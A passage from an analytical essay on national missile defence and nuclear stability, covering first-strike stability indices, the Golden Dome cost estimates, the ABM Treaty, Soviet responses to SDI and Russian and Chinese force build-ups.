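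Fetter gave three reasons for the difference. First, orbiting interceptors can reach only missiles that rise near them, so a launch from one point on the earth would face only a few interceptors, while a retaliation from all over Russia and the oceans would face many more. He calculated that the interceptors could engage about six times as many land-based missiles if they were launched from all of Russia's bases rather than from a single point. Second, commanders who had just suffered a nuclear attack could not fire in unison, which would give the defence more time. Third, stopping 99 warheads in 100 takes several shots at each, but a country that has struck first may be content to stop nine in ten, and so can spread the same interceptors over more warheads.

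Russia could try to reduce these advantages by gathering its submarines and firing their missiles together. Fetter objected that this might lead to hasty decisions to retaliate and would make the submarines easier to hunt. He calculated that, without defences, either country could kill 60 to 100 million people even after suffering a surprise attack, and concluded that a limited defence could cast doubt on this threat. His estimates describe the forces of the early 1990s, but the geometry of orbiting interceptors has not changed.

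### Measuring the incentive to strike first

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, tried to measure this danger. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) describes first-strike stability, which is close to crisis stability but requires each superpower to believe that the other sees no reason to attack first. A government with no wish to attack can therefore still weaken this stability by buying weapons that make an attack look attractive. The method compares what each side would lose by striking first with what it might lose by waiting and suffering the enemy's first strike. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler developed the method further in RAND's 1989 report *First-Strike Stability* and applied it to missile defences in 1990.

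The comparison can take the form of a ratio for each side, and multiplying the ratios gives a single index:

$$I = \frac{C_A(\text{first})}{C_A(\text{second})} \times \frac{C_B(\text{first})}{C_B(\text{second})}$$

Here $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the costs to countries A and B of striking first or second. An index of 1 means that neither side would suffer less by striking first. The closer the index is to 0, the more at least one side would gain by striking first.

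The 200-interceptor defence illustrates this. Suppose that each side has 1,500 warheads, and that $w$ arriving warheads destroy a share $1-e^{-w/50}$ of what a country values. Fifty warheads destroy 63 per cent, and each additional warhead destroys less than the one before. A country that strikes second loses practically everything it values, whether or not it has a defence. The loss to a country that strikes first depends on how many weapons its victim has left.

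| Who has a missile defence | Index if 50 warheads survive a first strike | Index if 500 survive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One side | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Both sides | 0.00006 | 1.00 |

*Same defence as above, with perfect tracking.*

If 500 warheads survive, the defence hardly matters, because about 360 of them still get through. If only 50 survive, striking first was already tempting, and the defence makes it far more so. A 20 per cent chance of total failure on each side would lift the index in the bottom row to about 0.02, still well below the 0.40 of two undefended countries. In the terms of Schelling's model, a defence raises the value of surprise, so a partial defence is dangerous mainly when combined with weapons that can destroy most of the enemy's forces before launch. The undefended side also has a reason to fire early, because its full force would overwhelm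 the defence, but the missiles left after an enemy strike might achieve nothing.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged first-strike stability between the superpowers to be robust, but found that a nationwide defence built in competition with the other side's offensive weapons would generally erode it. Some level of defence might stop accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and missiles from third countries without eroding stability. But the first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme President Reagan launched in 1983, seemed to exceed that level. They also concluded that any move to a world dominated by defences would require both sides to keep effective bombers. A defence against ballistic missiles does not stop bombers, so they could still retaliate.

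Four years earlier, Kent and DeValk (1986) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in a RAND study, *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*. They found that the United States could move to protection against missile attack without a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first, provided the defences were highly survivable. A stable transition was less likely if an enemy could destroy the defences, or if both sides went on building weapons able to destroy silos without protecting their own forces. The 1990 study describes what generally happens when the two governments compete, so it is compatible with the 1986 finding that a transition might be safe if both took the right precautions.

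Such an index counts the damage a government expects but almost nothing else that might restrain it. A score of 0.005 does not mean that war is likely, and a leader with no dispute worth fighting a war over would ignore the score. The index is most useful for comparing forces, for example to find out whether a planned defence would increase the incentive to strike first by more than making one's own missiles mobile would reduce it.

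### Good defences and bolder governments

In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Charles Glaser doubted that the superpowers would be safer if both had excellent defences, chiefly because a small technical advance by one side could upset the balance. If 1,360 warheads were already expected to get through, a rival would gain nothing by adding 50 more, but if both sides had perfect defences, the first to get 50 through would have an enormous advantage because the other could not retaliate. Each side would therefore watch for small advances by the other and feel pressed to match them. Even if the defences held, governments that no longer feared nuclear war might be more willing to fight a conventional one.

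Glaser's argument concerns the chance of war, but a defence also changes how much damage a war would do. A country that halves the damage it would suffer is better off unless war becomes more than twice as likely. Nobody can measure that change in likelihood, so Glaser's argument alone cannot establish whether a defence leaves a country better off. It does show that better technology would not automatically remove the problem, because the fragility he described is greatest when the defences are best.

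Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) uses a model of brinkmanship to study a limited American defence against a small nuclear state. In the model, neither side chooses nuclear war, but each takes steps that raise the risk of one until somebody backs down. A defended state has less to lose, so it will accept more risk before giving way. This can force its opponent to back down, but it can also lead both sides to go further in a crisis than they would have without the defence.

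A much simpler calculation than Powell's shows the trade-off. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1 to a government, backing down is worth 0 and suffering a nuclear strike on its territory is worth -9. Without a defence, the government will stand firm as long as the risk of a nuclear launch is below 10 per cent. With a defence that has an even chance of stopping the attack, it will stand firm up to a risk of 18 per cent. At those limits, the defence lowers the chance of being hit only from 10 to 9 per cent, because a launch is nearly twice as likely. If the government wrongly believes that the defence works 80 per cent of the time, it will stand firm up to a 36 per cent risk of a launch. Overconfidence can therefore leave it in more danger than having no defence, because its risk of being hit could reach 18 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

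This result depends on the government fully using its new freedom. A government that behaved as before would be safer, and an opponent who expected it to stand firm might never start the crisis.

### The case for defending

Successive American governments chose to leave the country open to a large Russian or Chinese attack. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), they reasoned that a defence might provoke an arms race and lead an adversary to strike first in a crisis. Supporters of missile defence reject this reasoning for several reasons.

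Supporters' oldest argument is that a defence makes the result of an attack harder to predict. An attacker who wants to destroy a particular set of bunkers and airfields cannot know which warheads will get through, and so which targets will survive. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* went further and argued that the lack of defences is the root cause of instability in a crisis. It argued that two sides with only offensive weapons may be calm in peacetime but could panic in an extreme crisis, because each knows that it can protect its forces only by firing them. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* makes a similar argument for the present American programme, quoting Robert Peters, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, who says that an attacker should expect both to fail in his objectives and to suffer an unacceptable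 response.

A missile defence deters an attacker that must destroy hundreds of targets at once, because the attacker cannot be sure enough of its missiles will get through. But a defence also helps a country that has struck first, because its victim cannot be sure the retaliation will get through. This benefit is limited because planners tend to assume the worst. A country that does not trust its own defence is less likely to attack than the stability index suggests, though a rival that plans for that defence to work is more likely to build more weapons.

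A stronger argument is that a defence can protect the retaliatory force. If 100 of the interceptors described above guarded 25 of the 300 silos in the previous section's example, with two shots at each incoming warhead, about 33 silos would survive instead of 12. The attacker must not know which 25 silos are defended, so that he would have to send more warheads to all 300 to be sure of overwhelming the defence. The same 100 interceptors would stop only about 70 warheads if they were used to protect the whole country against 1,500. Defending command posts similarly makes it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it.

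Supporters also want to stop small attacks, whether accidental, unauthorised or from a state that deterrence might not restrain. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, list sizes that defence planners have considered:

- a single missile launched by accident, with five to ten warheads;
- a limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce the United States, with a dozen missiles and 60 warheads;
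- an unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine, with 16 missiles and about 100 warheads;
- a North Korean attack, which may soon be possible, with 20 intercontinental missiles that each carry several warheads.

Deterrence does not prevent an accidental launch, and once one has happened a defence is the only protection left. The 200-interceptor defence would have about a 92 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in a launch of ten without decoys, but it would let about nine through in a launch of 100. Fetter thought that a system which let a submarine commander destroy New York, Chicago and Washington could hardly justify its cost. He also noted that Russia and the United States could prevent accidents more cheaply and reliably, for example by sharing warning data or fitting missiles with a device that destroys them after a mistaken launch. Such devices would not stop a deliberate North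 Korean attack.

The American defence against North Korea also shows how hard it is to separate the purposes of a defence. A US intelligence estimate cited in the Atlantic Council paper puts North Korea's force at 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. If each carried one warhead, a full North Korean attack would be as large as the weakened retaliation in the leakage example. Any defence large enough to stop that attack would also have enough interceptors for the retaliation, although Russian decoys would be better. In *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Wilkening recommended that a limited American system have only about 20 interceptors, to reduce the political reaction from Russia and China. Twenty interceptors would almost certainly stop five simple warheads but only about 14 out of 50, so a North Korean force of the size now expected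 would overwhelm them.

### Defending points instead of the whole country

Engineers distinguish point defences from wide-area defences. As Nacouzi explains in a briefing for ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, point defences protect particular assets, such as missile fields, command sites or a city, and destroy warheads near the end of their flight. Russia's system around Moscow is an example. Wide-area defences protect whole countries and destroy missiles earlier, while they are rising or coasting through space.

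Point defences of weapons and command posts mainly protect a country's ability to strike back, whereas an area defence also protects its cities from an enemy's retaliation. The Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, which disagrees with the other paper from the same institute, proposes building only point defences. These would protect early-warning sites, national leaders, submarine ports and a few economic targets such as dams and refineries. The paper rules out interceptors in space because they cannot be limited to chosen places. It argues that this plan would cost much less than a national shield and would give a president more time to decide in a crisis.

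The proposal leaves out the 450 American missile silos, on the grounds that the United States could launch those missiles on warning. That saves interceptors, but the country would still depend on a hurried decision to launch. Protecting the silos would reduce this pressure but cost much more. Rivals may also distrust a limited defence. A country whose leaders are safe from retaliation might be readier to start a war, and defences around ports and refineries could look like the beginning of a larger system. A national shield would arouse more suspicion, since under the limited defence an enemy could still be sure of destroying most American cities.

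### Tests, decoys and machine learning

The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without demonstrating that any system can intercept even one intercontinental missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack, according to Lamb and Grego. Over the next 15 years, they do not expect the present ground-based system to be reliable against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures. In tests since 1999, that system has hit its target a little over half the time. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of success, firing four at each of 50 warheads would let two through on average, and the chance of stopping all 50 would be one in eight. The test crews knew roughly what was coming, so the results are probably a better guide to whether the interceptors function than to how they would perform in a war.

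Telling decoys from warheads is the hardest part. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon or cool its surface so that heat-seeking sensors cannot find it. The defence has to set a threshold for treating an object as a warhead. If the threshold is low, it wastes interceptors on decoys, and if it is high, it lets some warheads through without firing at them. To set the threshold well, the defence must know what the enemy's warheads and decoys look like to radar and infrared sensors, which it learns largely by watching the enemy's tests. Wilkening described tests in which two prototype interceptors reportedly told decoys from warheads, but added that outsiders could hardly check the claim. He thought that a well-funded American programme might keep ahead of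 North Korean or Iranian countermeasures, but probably not Russian or Chinese ones.

Machine learning might improve this sorting by finding small differences in how objects spin, cool or reflect radar. In the earlier case of 50 warheads and 150 decoys, a defence that cannot tell them apart lets 15 warheads through. If a program recognises 49 of the warheads and rejects 90 per cent of the decoys, the defence has only 64 targets and can fire three times at each, which reduces the expected number of warheads that get through to about two. But if the enemy changes its decoys and the program mistakes half of the warheads for decoys, 25 get through without being shot at, more than if the defence had not used the program.

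The second result is a real danger because the enemy chooses the decoys and may keep the best ones for a war. A program that has learned from peacetime tests will then make the same mistake about many warheads at once, and this kind of shared failure does the most damage to a defence in Wilkening's model. Software also cannot find a difference that the sensors do not record, for instance if every warhead and decoy travels inside an identical balloon at the same temperature. The Atlantic Council's paper in favour of Golden Dome lists artificial intelligence, cheaper launches and better sensors among the advances that make a national defence more feasible. Cheaper launches clearly reduce the cost of putting interceptors in orbit, but AI's contribution to recognising decoys is harder to judge because any good data on Russian or Chinese decoys would be secret.

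Another way to address the problem is to use orbiting interceptors, which can hit a missile while its engines are still burning and before it releases any decoys. They have only a few minutes to do so, and because they circle the earth, most of them are too far from any given launch site at any moment to hit a missile fired from it.

### The 2026 design and its cost

Golden Dome is the national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country. The Pentagon has not published its full design, so in May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, priced a system of its own that would broadly do what Trump ordered. The CBO estimated that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. Acquiring it would cost just over $1 trillion,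 about 70 per cent of which would go on interceptors in space.

The design has four layers of interceptors: one in space, two on the surface that cover wide areas and one that defends smaller regions. The surface layers would include three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, four land-based versions of the Navy's Aegis system and 35 regional sectors (Washington Examiner, *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026). The administration's cost estimates are far lower than CBO's $1.2 trillion. Trump put the cost at $175 billion in May 2025, and General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, later raised it to $185 billion (*CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). CBO, as quoted in the Army Times (2026), suggested that the Pentagon may be planning a more limited system, expecting money from other budgets, or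 both, so the estimates may not describe the same defence.

CBO found that its design could "fully engage" an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China. Engaging a warhead means firing at it, so some could still get through. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system, and Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes CBO as saying that it "would not be an impenetrable shield". CBO also raised the possibility that the defence would deter small attacks and encourage large ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. A government that might have fired a dozen missiles as a warning would have to fire many more or none.

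The incentive to strike first depends more on whether a defence could stop the reduced retaliation that follows a first strike than on whether it could stop a full-scale attack. The three long-range sites in CBO's design would hold 180 interceptors, close to the 200 in the leakage example, and the layer in space would add to them. Such a system could stop most of a 50-warhead retaliation if it worked and the decoys did not. Lamb and Grego include "a ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that advocates of a limited defence hope to stop, although they regard defence against even these attacks as very difficult. They also report that Golden Dome's leaders now intend to start by defending against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Russian and Chinese planners have to judge what the interceptors could do after an American first strike, whatever their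 stated purpose.

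## How rivals respond to a missile defence that does not yet work

Rivals often respond to a missile defence years before anyone knows whether it works. A new missile takes a decade or more to develop and then serves for decades, so planners have to prepare for the defences it may meet later. Russia, for example, ordered its Sarmat heavy missile in 2011 and was still getting it ready for service in November 2026.

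### Why planners assume the worst

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that adversaries react to what a defence might become as well as what it can do now. A large budget and an ambitious goal can therefore provoke them even if the interceptors perform badly. A government wastes money on missiles if it overestimates an enemy's defence, but may lose its ability to retaliate if it underestimates that defence.

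A short calculation gives an idea of how much this caution can add to an arsenal. Suppose a government wants $R$ warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike, and that a share $s$ of its arsenal would survive that strike. The enemy has $I$ interceptors, each with a chance $k$ of destroying a warhead. As long as the surviving warheads outnumber the interceptors, the government needs an arsenal of

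$$N = \frac{R + kI}{s}$$

| Defence that the planner expects | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 100 interceptors that work 55% of the time | 525 |
| 100 interceptors that always work | 750 |
| 200 interceptors that always work | 1,250 |

*The government wants 50 warheads to arrive, and one-fifth of its arsenal would survive a first strike.*

If the planner prepares for the defence in the last row but the enemy has the one in the second, the planner buys 1,250 warheads, more than twice as many as he needs. The enemy may then build more interceptors. A government can instead answer a defence by hiding or protecting its missiles better. If four-fifths of the arsenal would survive instead of one-fifth, even the last row requires only about 310 warheads.

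### The possible answers and their cost

A government that wants to get past a defence can

- add warheads to its existing missiles, or build more missiles;
- use decoys and other countermeasures that confuse the defence's sensors;
- choose other flight paths, with gliders that manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, weapons that enter orbit and descend from an unexpected direction, or low-flying cruise missiles;
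- attack the defence itself, for instance by destroying its satellites or disrupting its computers.

Adding warheads is the quickest response if a country has spare ones in storage. Decoys reduce the number it has to add. In the second row of the table, three perfect decoys for each warhead would cut the arsenal needed from 525 warheads to about 320. Decoys on hidden missiles mainly preserve the ability to retaliate, but weapons that destroy satellites are more dangerous because they could also blind an enemy in a crisis.

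The best-known cost comparison comes from a memorandum that McNamara's office drafted in December 1966 on Nike-X, a proposed American missile defence. It estimated that the attacker could get through by spending $1 for every $4 the defender spent. *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, objects that this ratio applies only to a light attack, so it compares the full cost of a nationwide system with the cost of relatively few Soviet missiles. This is a fair criticism of the ratio as a measure of total cost, but in an arms race each side mainly has to consider what it would cost to cancel the other's next step.

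Expanding a space-based defence to counter more missiles is extremely expensive, because most interceptors are out of range at any given moment. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the Congressional Budget Office suggested that engaging ten intercontinental missiles at once might take about 7,800 armed satellites. Their orbits are so low that they might burn up within five years and need replacing. If a rival could launch 20 missiles at once from the same area, the United States might need about twice as many satellites.

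The comparison is less favourable to a rival whose missiles are easy to destroy. In the second row of the table, the rival must buy almost three more warheads for each interceptor, because it will lose four out of five before launch.

### The misread "Tallinn line"

In July 1964 an American spy satellite photographed launch sites under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and near the Russian town of Cherepovets. The pictures showed roads, fences and launch positions, but no missiles. American intelligence already knew that the Soviet Union was working on missile defence. In November the Soviets paraded an interceptor through Moscow. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces how American agencies interpreted the sites and how the United States responded.

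The United States responded with the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Many officers had disliked the idea because they expected the government to use it to save money. Twenty missiles with ten warheads each could replace 200 single-warhead missiles, but an enemy would then have only 20 targets to destroy. Decoys might fail against a large Soviet defence, but if 150 warheads were aimed at a city with 100 interceptors, at least 50 would be sure to get through. The United States could therefore now justify keeping all 200 missiles and giving them 2,000 warheads.

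In November 1964, the United States decided to deploy MIRVs. A few weeks later, its intelligence agencies said in a joint estimate that it was too early to judge what the Tallinn sites were for.

The known missile defence around Moscow was too small to matter much. The Soviets planned 128 interceptors and built launchers for only 64, while by 1966 the United States had more than 1,400 land- and sea-based missiles. The Tallinn system eventually had over 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, so it could have provided at least 1,800 interceptors if its missiles had been able to hit warheads.

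By 1967 the CIA was convinced that the Soviet missiles could not intercept ballistic missiles. The radars resembled those of other anti-aircraft systems, and analysts had found no storage for the nuclear warheads that an interceptor would probably need. A missile had looked wingless in an earlier photograph only because a shadow hid its wings. Wings are useful only inside the atmosphere, so the missile's main targets had to be aircraft.

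The head of Air Force intelligence still believed that the system could defend a wide area against missiles, partly because the Americans had not identified many Soviet radar signals. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought this unlikely, but he considered it dangerous that nobody could rule it out. Navy intelligence agreed with the CIA. A CIA officer wrote in an internal memo that outside agendas strongly influenced the agencies' positions. Alert 5's *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019) notes that the system was in fact the S-200, an anti-aircraft missile.

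The United States had other reasons to develop MIRVs besides the Tallinn sites. American work on decoys had already sped up in 1961 as estimates of Soviet defences changed, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. Putting several warheads on each missile also allowed an attack on more silos. But the discovery of the sites helped win over sceptics. By the time the CIA had settled its view, the programme had other supporters and uses, and it went ahead. The Soviet Union later put multiple warheads on its own missiles, which became the main threat to American silos in the "window of vulnerability" debate.

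### The ABM Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per side. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, and the United States briefly operated one in North Dakota.

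Several provisions dealt with the uncertainty that had made the Tallinn sites alarming. The parties promised not to give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to intercept strategic warheads, or to test them for that purpose. They also restricted the location of large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can easily see. A country preparing a nationwide defence would therefore give its rival years of warning. The treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

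The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one reason for adding warheads, but the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union kept installing multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and their strategic arsenals grew for more than a decade. Limits on defence were therefore not enough to stop the arms race, though they may have kept it from becoming worse.

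### The Soviet answer to "Star Wars"

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme, so in the 1980s the Soviet Union had to respond to a defence that did not yet exist. Some of Reagan's admirers believe SDI forced Moscow into a technological race it could not afford. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tests this belief against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry.

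Soviet leaders publicly accused the United States of trying to deny them the ability to retaliate after an American first strike. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still used SDI to ask for money, and in July 1985 the government approved two very large research programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for weapons in space. The programmes were meant to prepare the technology for a Soviet defence by 1995, but they did not commit the government to deploying one.

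Many of the projects were older than SDI. The Skif laser spacecraft dated from 1976, and the space programme even included the Mir space station. Podvig suggests that the industry probably bundled such projects to secure funding. A mock-up of Skif flew in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. The leadership had already cancelled most of its experiments to avoid damaging arms talks.

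By then Soviet leaders were turning to what they called an asymmetric response, which aimed to defeat the American defence instead of copying it. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans, approved in 1987, covered every stage of a missile's flight:

- new engines would burn out sooner and give orbiting weapons less time to fire;
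- missiles would rotate or carry heat-absorbing material to protect them from lasers;
- decoys, manoeuvring warheads and gliders would make later interception harder;
- anti-satellite weapons would attack the defence itself.

Designers also considered giving the large SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face eight targets while the engines were still burning. Most of the planned measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviet Union did not deploy them, because they were meant for use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The next generation of missiles, which could have carried the new equipment, was not due until the mid-1990s anyway.

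Having an affordable response to SDI made it easier for Moscow to drop its demand for limits on the programme and sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Podvig (2013) concludes that SDI complicated arms control and did not hasten the end of the Cold War. He also rejects the claim that SDI discouraged the Soviets from investing in missiles, since they started several new missile projects in response. Kataev's papers are strong evidence about weapons programmes but weaker evidence about what Soviet leaders privately feared. The large 1985 programmes suggest that the fear was real, or at least that it was useful to the defence industry.

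### Russian weapons after the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, mainly to build a defence against states such as North Korea. It has since deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. But Russia could no longer count on a legal limit to their number. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons and presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal, according to Lamb and Grego.

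| Weapon | How it would avoid a defence | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile | Carries many warheads or gliders, and might approach from the south | Two successful flights and at least three failures; preparing for service |
| Avangard, a glider launched by a missile | Manoeuvres at high speed in the atmosphere | In service since 2019, according to Russia |
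| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low over very long distances | Russia claims a flight of over 14,000 km in 2025, after several failures |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | In the final stage of development, according to Putin |

In May 2026, Putin described both Burevestnik and Poseidon as nearly finished, according to Ta Nea's *Ρωσία* (2026). The claim about Burevestnik's flight comes from Russia itself, and SIPRI repeats it with caution.

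Sarmat has the best-documented record. It was due to enter service between 2018 and 2020 (Federation of American Scientists, *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM*). Its first flight, in April 2022, succeeded, but tests failed in February 2023, September 2024 and November 2025. In the September 2024 failure, the missile probably exploded shortly after ignition or launch, leaving a large crater where its silo had been (Mutalov 2024, *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*). A test on 12 May 2026 succeeded, and the commander of Russia's missile forces promised a first regiment by the end of the year (The Moscow Times 2026, *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026*). Satellite pictures suggested in November that Russia might be preparing the missile for duty (Murdoch 2026, *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated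 test failures*).

The commander also said that Sarmat was guaranteed to penetrate existing and future defences, according to *Straight Out of the Silo* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Putin claims a range of more than 35,000 kilometres. This would allow an attack over the South Pole, a route of roughly 30,000 kilometres that avoids interceptors positioned for missiles coming from the north. CNN (2024) gave the range as 18,000 kilometres, which is long enough for the northern route but not the southern one.

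Two successful tests are little evidence that Russia's Sarmat missile is reliable. But American planners have to consider how it may perform in the 2030s, just as Russian planners consider future interceptors. An offensive weapon, like a defence, can therefore provoke a response even if it performs badly.

### Reactions to Golden Dome

Russia and China objected to Golden Dome within months of President Trump's order of January 2025. In a joint statement that May, they called it "deeply destabilising" and a complete rejection of the link between offensive and defensive weapons, according to Minval.az's *Москва и Пекин обрушились с критикой на план Трампа*. Soha's *Nga* reported that the two governments held consultations in Moscow on missile defence in November. In January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the project "highly provocative", Fox News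 reported.

In their joint declaration of 20 May 2026, Russia and China objected to a defence that would destroy missiles of every type, including those of major powers, at every stage of flight and even before launch, according to The Straits Times' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. They also condemned preparations for strikes meant to "decapitate and disarm" an enemy. In the declaration, they expressed a fear of a first strike followed by interception of the few missiles that remain.

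Such statements take little effort, and both governments would probably criticise any large American weapons programme. Less than two years is also too short to develop a new missile in response. The first physical response is more likely to be Russia adding warheads to its existing missiles, which New START no longer limits. Russia's land-based missiles carry about 890 warheads, and it has more in storage for them. If the 180 long-range surface interceptors in CBO's version of Golden Dome worked 55 per cent of the time, they would stop about 100 warheads. Russia could offset this in a full attack by loading another 100.

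Some supporters see Golden Dome as a way to gain concessions before it is built. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Fox News that it was already "an incredible bargaining chip". But a defence is of little use in bargaining if its owner will not trade it away. The Soviet Union did offer deep cuts in offensive weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but it withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

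Diplomacy has achieved little so far. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

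### What explains China's build-up?

China is a better test of the mechanism than Russia, because it had only about 30 intercontinental weapons in 2006, few enough for even a modest defence to matter. Suppose ten of them had survived an American first strike. If the United States fired four of its current 44 interceptors at each, with a 55 per cent chance of success per shot, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all ten. If 100 warheads survived, the 44 interceptors would stop only about 24. A Chinese planner who feared this defence therefore had good reason to want a larger arsenal.

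The timing of China's build-up fits less well with the view that American missile defence caused it. China's arsenal grew slowly after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and still had only about 290 warheads in 2019. Long development times explain part of this delay but probably not all of it. Analysts discovered the new silo fields in satellite pictures in 2021, more than three years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so that programme cannot have started the build-up, though it may make the build-up larger.

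American weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch give China another reason to expand its nuclear arsenal. Precise conventional weapons are especially worrying because a president might be readier to use them than nuclear ones. China also fears that AI will help the United States find its mobile missiles. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan found growing concern in Chinese-language sources about American missile defences, conventional strikes and a greater American readiness to use nuclear weapons first.

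The new weapons partly fit both military explanations. The silos make a first strike harder, because attacking 300 of them with two warheads each would take 600 warheads, about a third of those the United States has deployed. In 2021 China also tested a weapon that travelled around the world and released a glider. Such a weapon could approach from the south, but it would be an expensive choice if China were not trying to get past missile defences.

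Other explanations are mainly political. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao argued that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's rise. Xi's personal authority and the interests of the missile forces may also have helped the programme grow. China displayed several new nuclear systems at its 2025 military parade, which is consistent with a desire for status, but governments also parade weapons to deter rivals.

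A possible war over Taiwan gives China another reason to build a larger nuclear arsenal. If the United States could threaten nuclear use without fearing much retaliation, it might deter a Chinese invasion or force China to stop one. A larger arsenal would make that threat less credible. China would have this reason even if the United States dismantled all its missile defences, but the defences make it stronger.

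American defences and counterforce weapons help explain why a few dozen long-range missiles no longer seemed enough to China. They do not explain well why China waited until the late 2010s to expand its arsenal or why it then did so quickly. Xi's ambitions, Taiwan and China's greater wealth probably matter more to the timing and speed. SIPRI reports that advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States want to deploy more warheads in response to China's build-up.

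### Would they have built these weapons anyway?

Supporters of missile defence can reply that Russia and China would have modernised their forces anyway, and that Washington should not take the blame for their decisions. There is considerable evidence for this in Russia's case. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia is close to finishing a decades-long replacement of most of its nuclear-capable systems. Putin said in May 2026 that work on Russia's deterrent forces had resumed in the early 2000s after a very difficult period. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile, and Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* cites an estimate that 46 Sarmats will eventually take over its role. Russia would almost certainly have wanted a replacement even if the ABM Treaty had survived.

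Money, relations between the American and Russian governments, and treaties on offensive weapons seem to have influenced the two countries' warhead numbers more than missile defences have. Their strategic arsenals grew for years after the ABM Treaty limited defences, and shrank for more than a decade after the United States left the treaty.

Missile defence had a clearer effect on the kinds of weapon Russia chose. Ordinary ballistic missiles could already overwhelm 44 interceptors, so a country worried only about ageing equipment would hardly need a nuclear-powered torpedo or a cruise missile with a reactor. In 1987 the NPO Mashinostroyeniya design bureau, which later developed Avangard, proposed a missile with a gliding warhead called Albatros and presented it as a way to defeat SDI. The idea behind Avangard therefore predates the American withdrawal by 15 years, which supports the claim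 that Russia would have pursued it anyway, but it began as an answer to an earlier American defence.

Russia and China are responsible for what they build, but an American government deciding whether to buy a missile defence still has to count the weapons they are likely to add in response, though not those they would have built anyway.

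## Why a feared breakthrough can lead to war, an arms race or restraint

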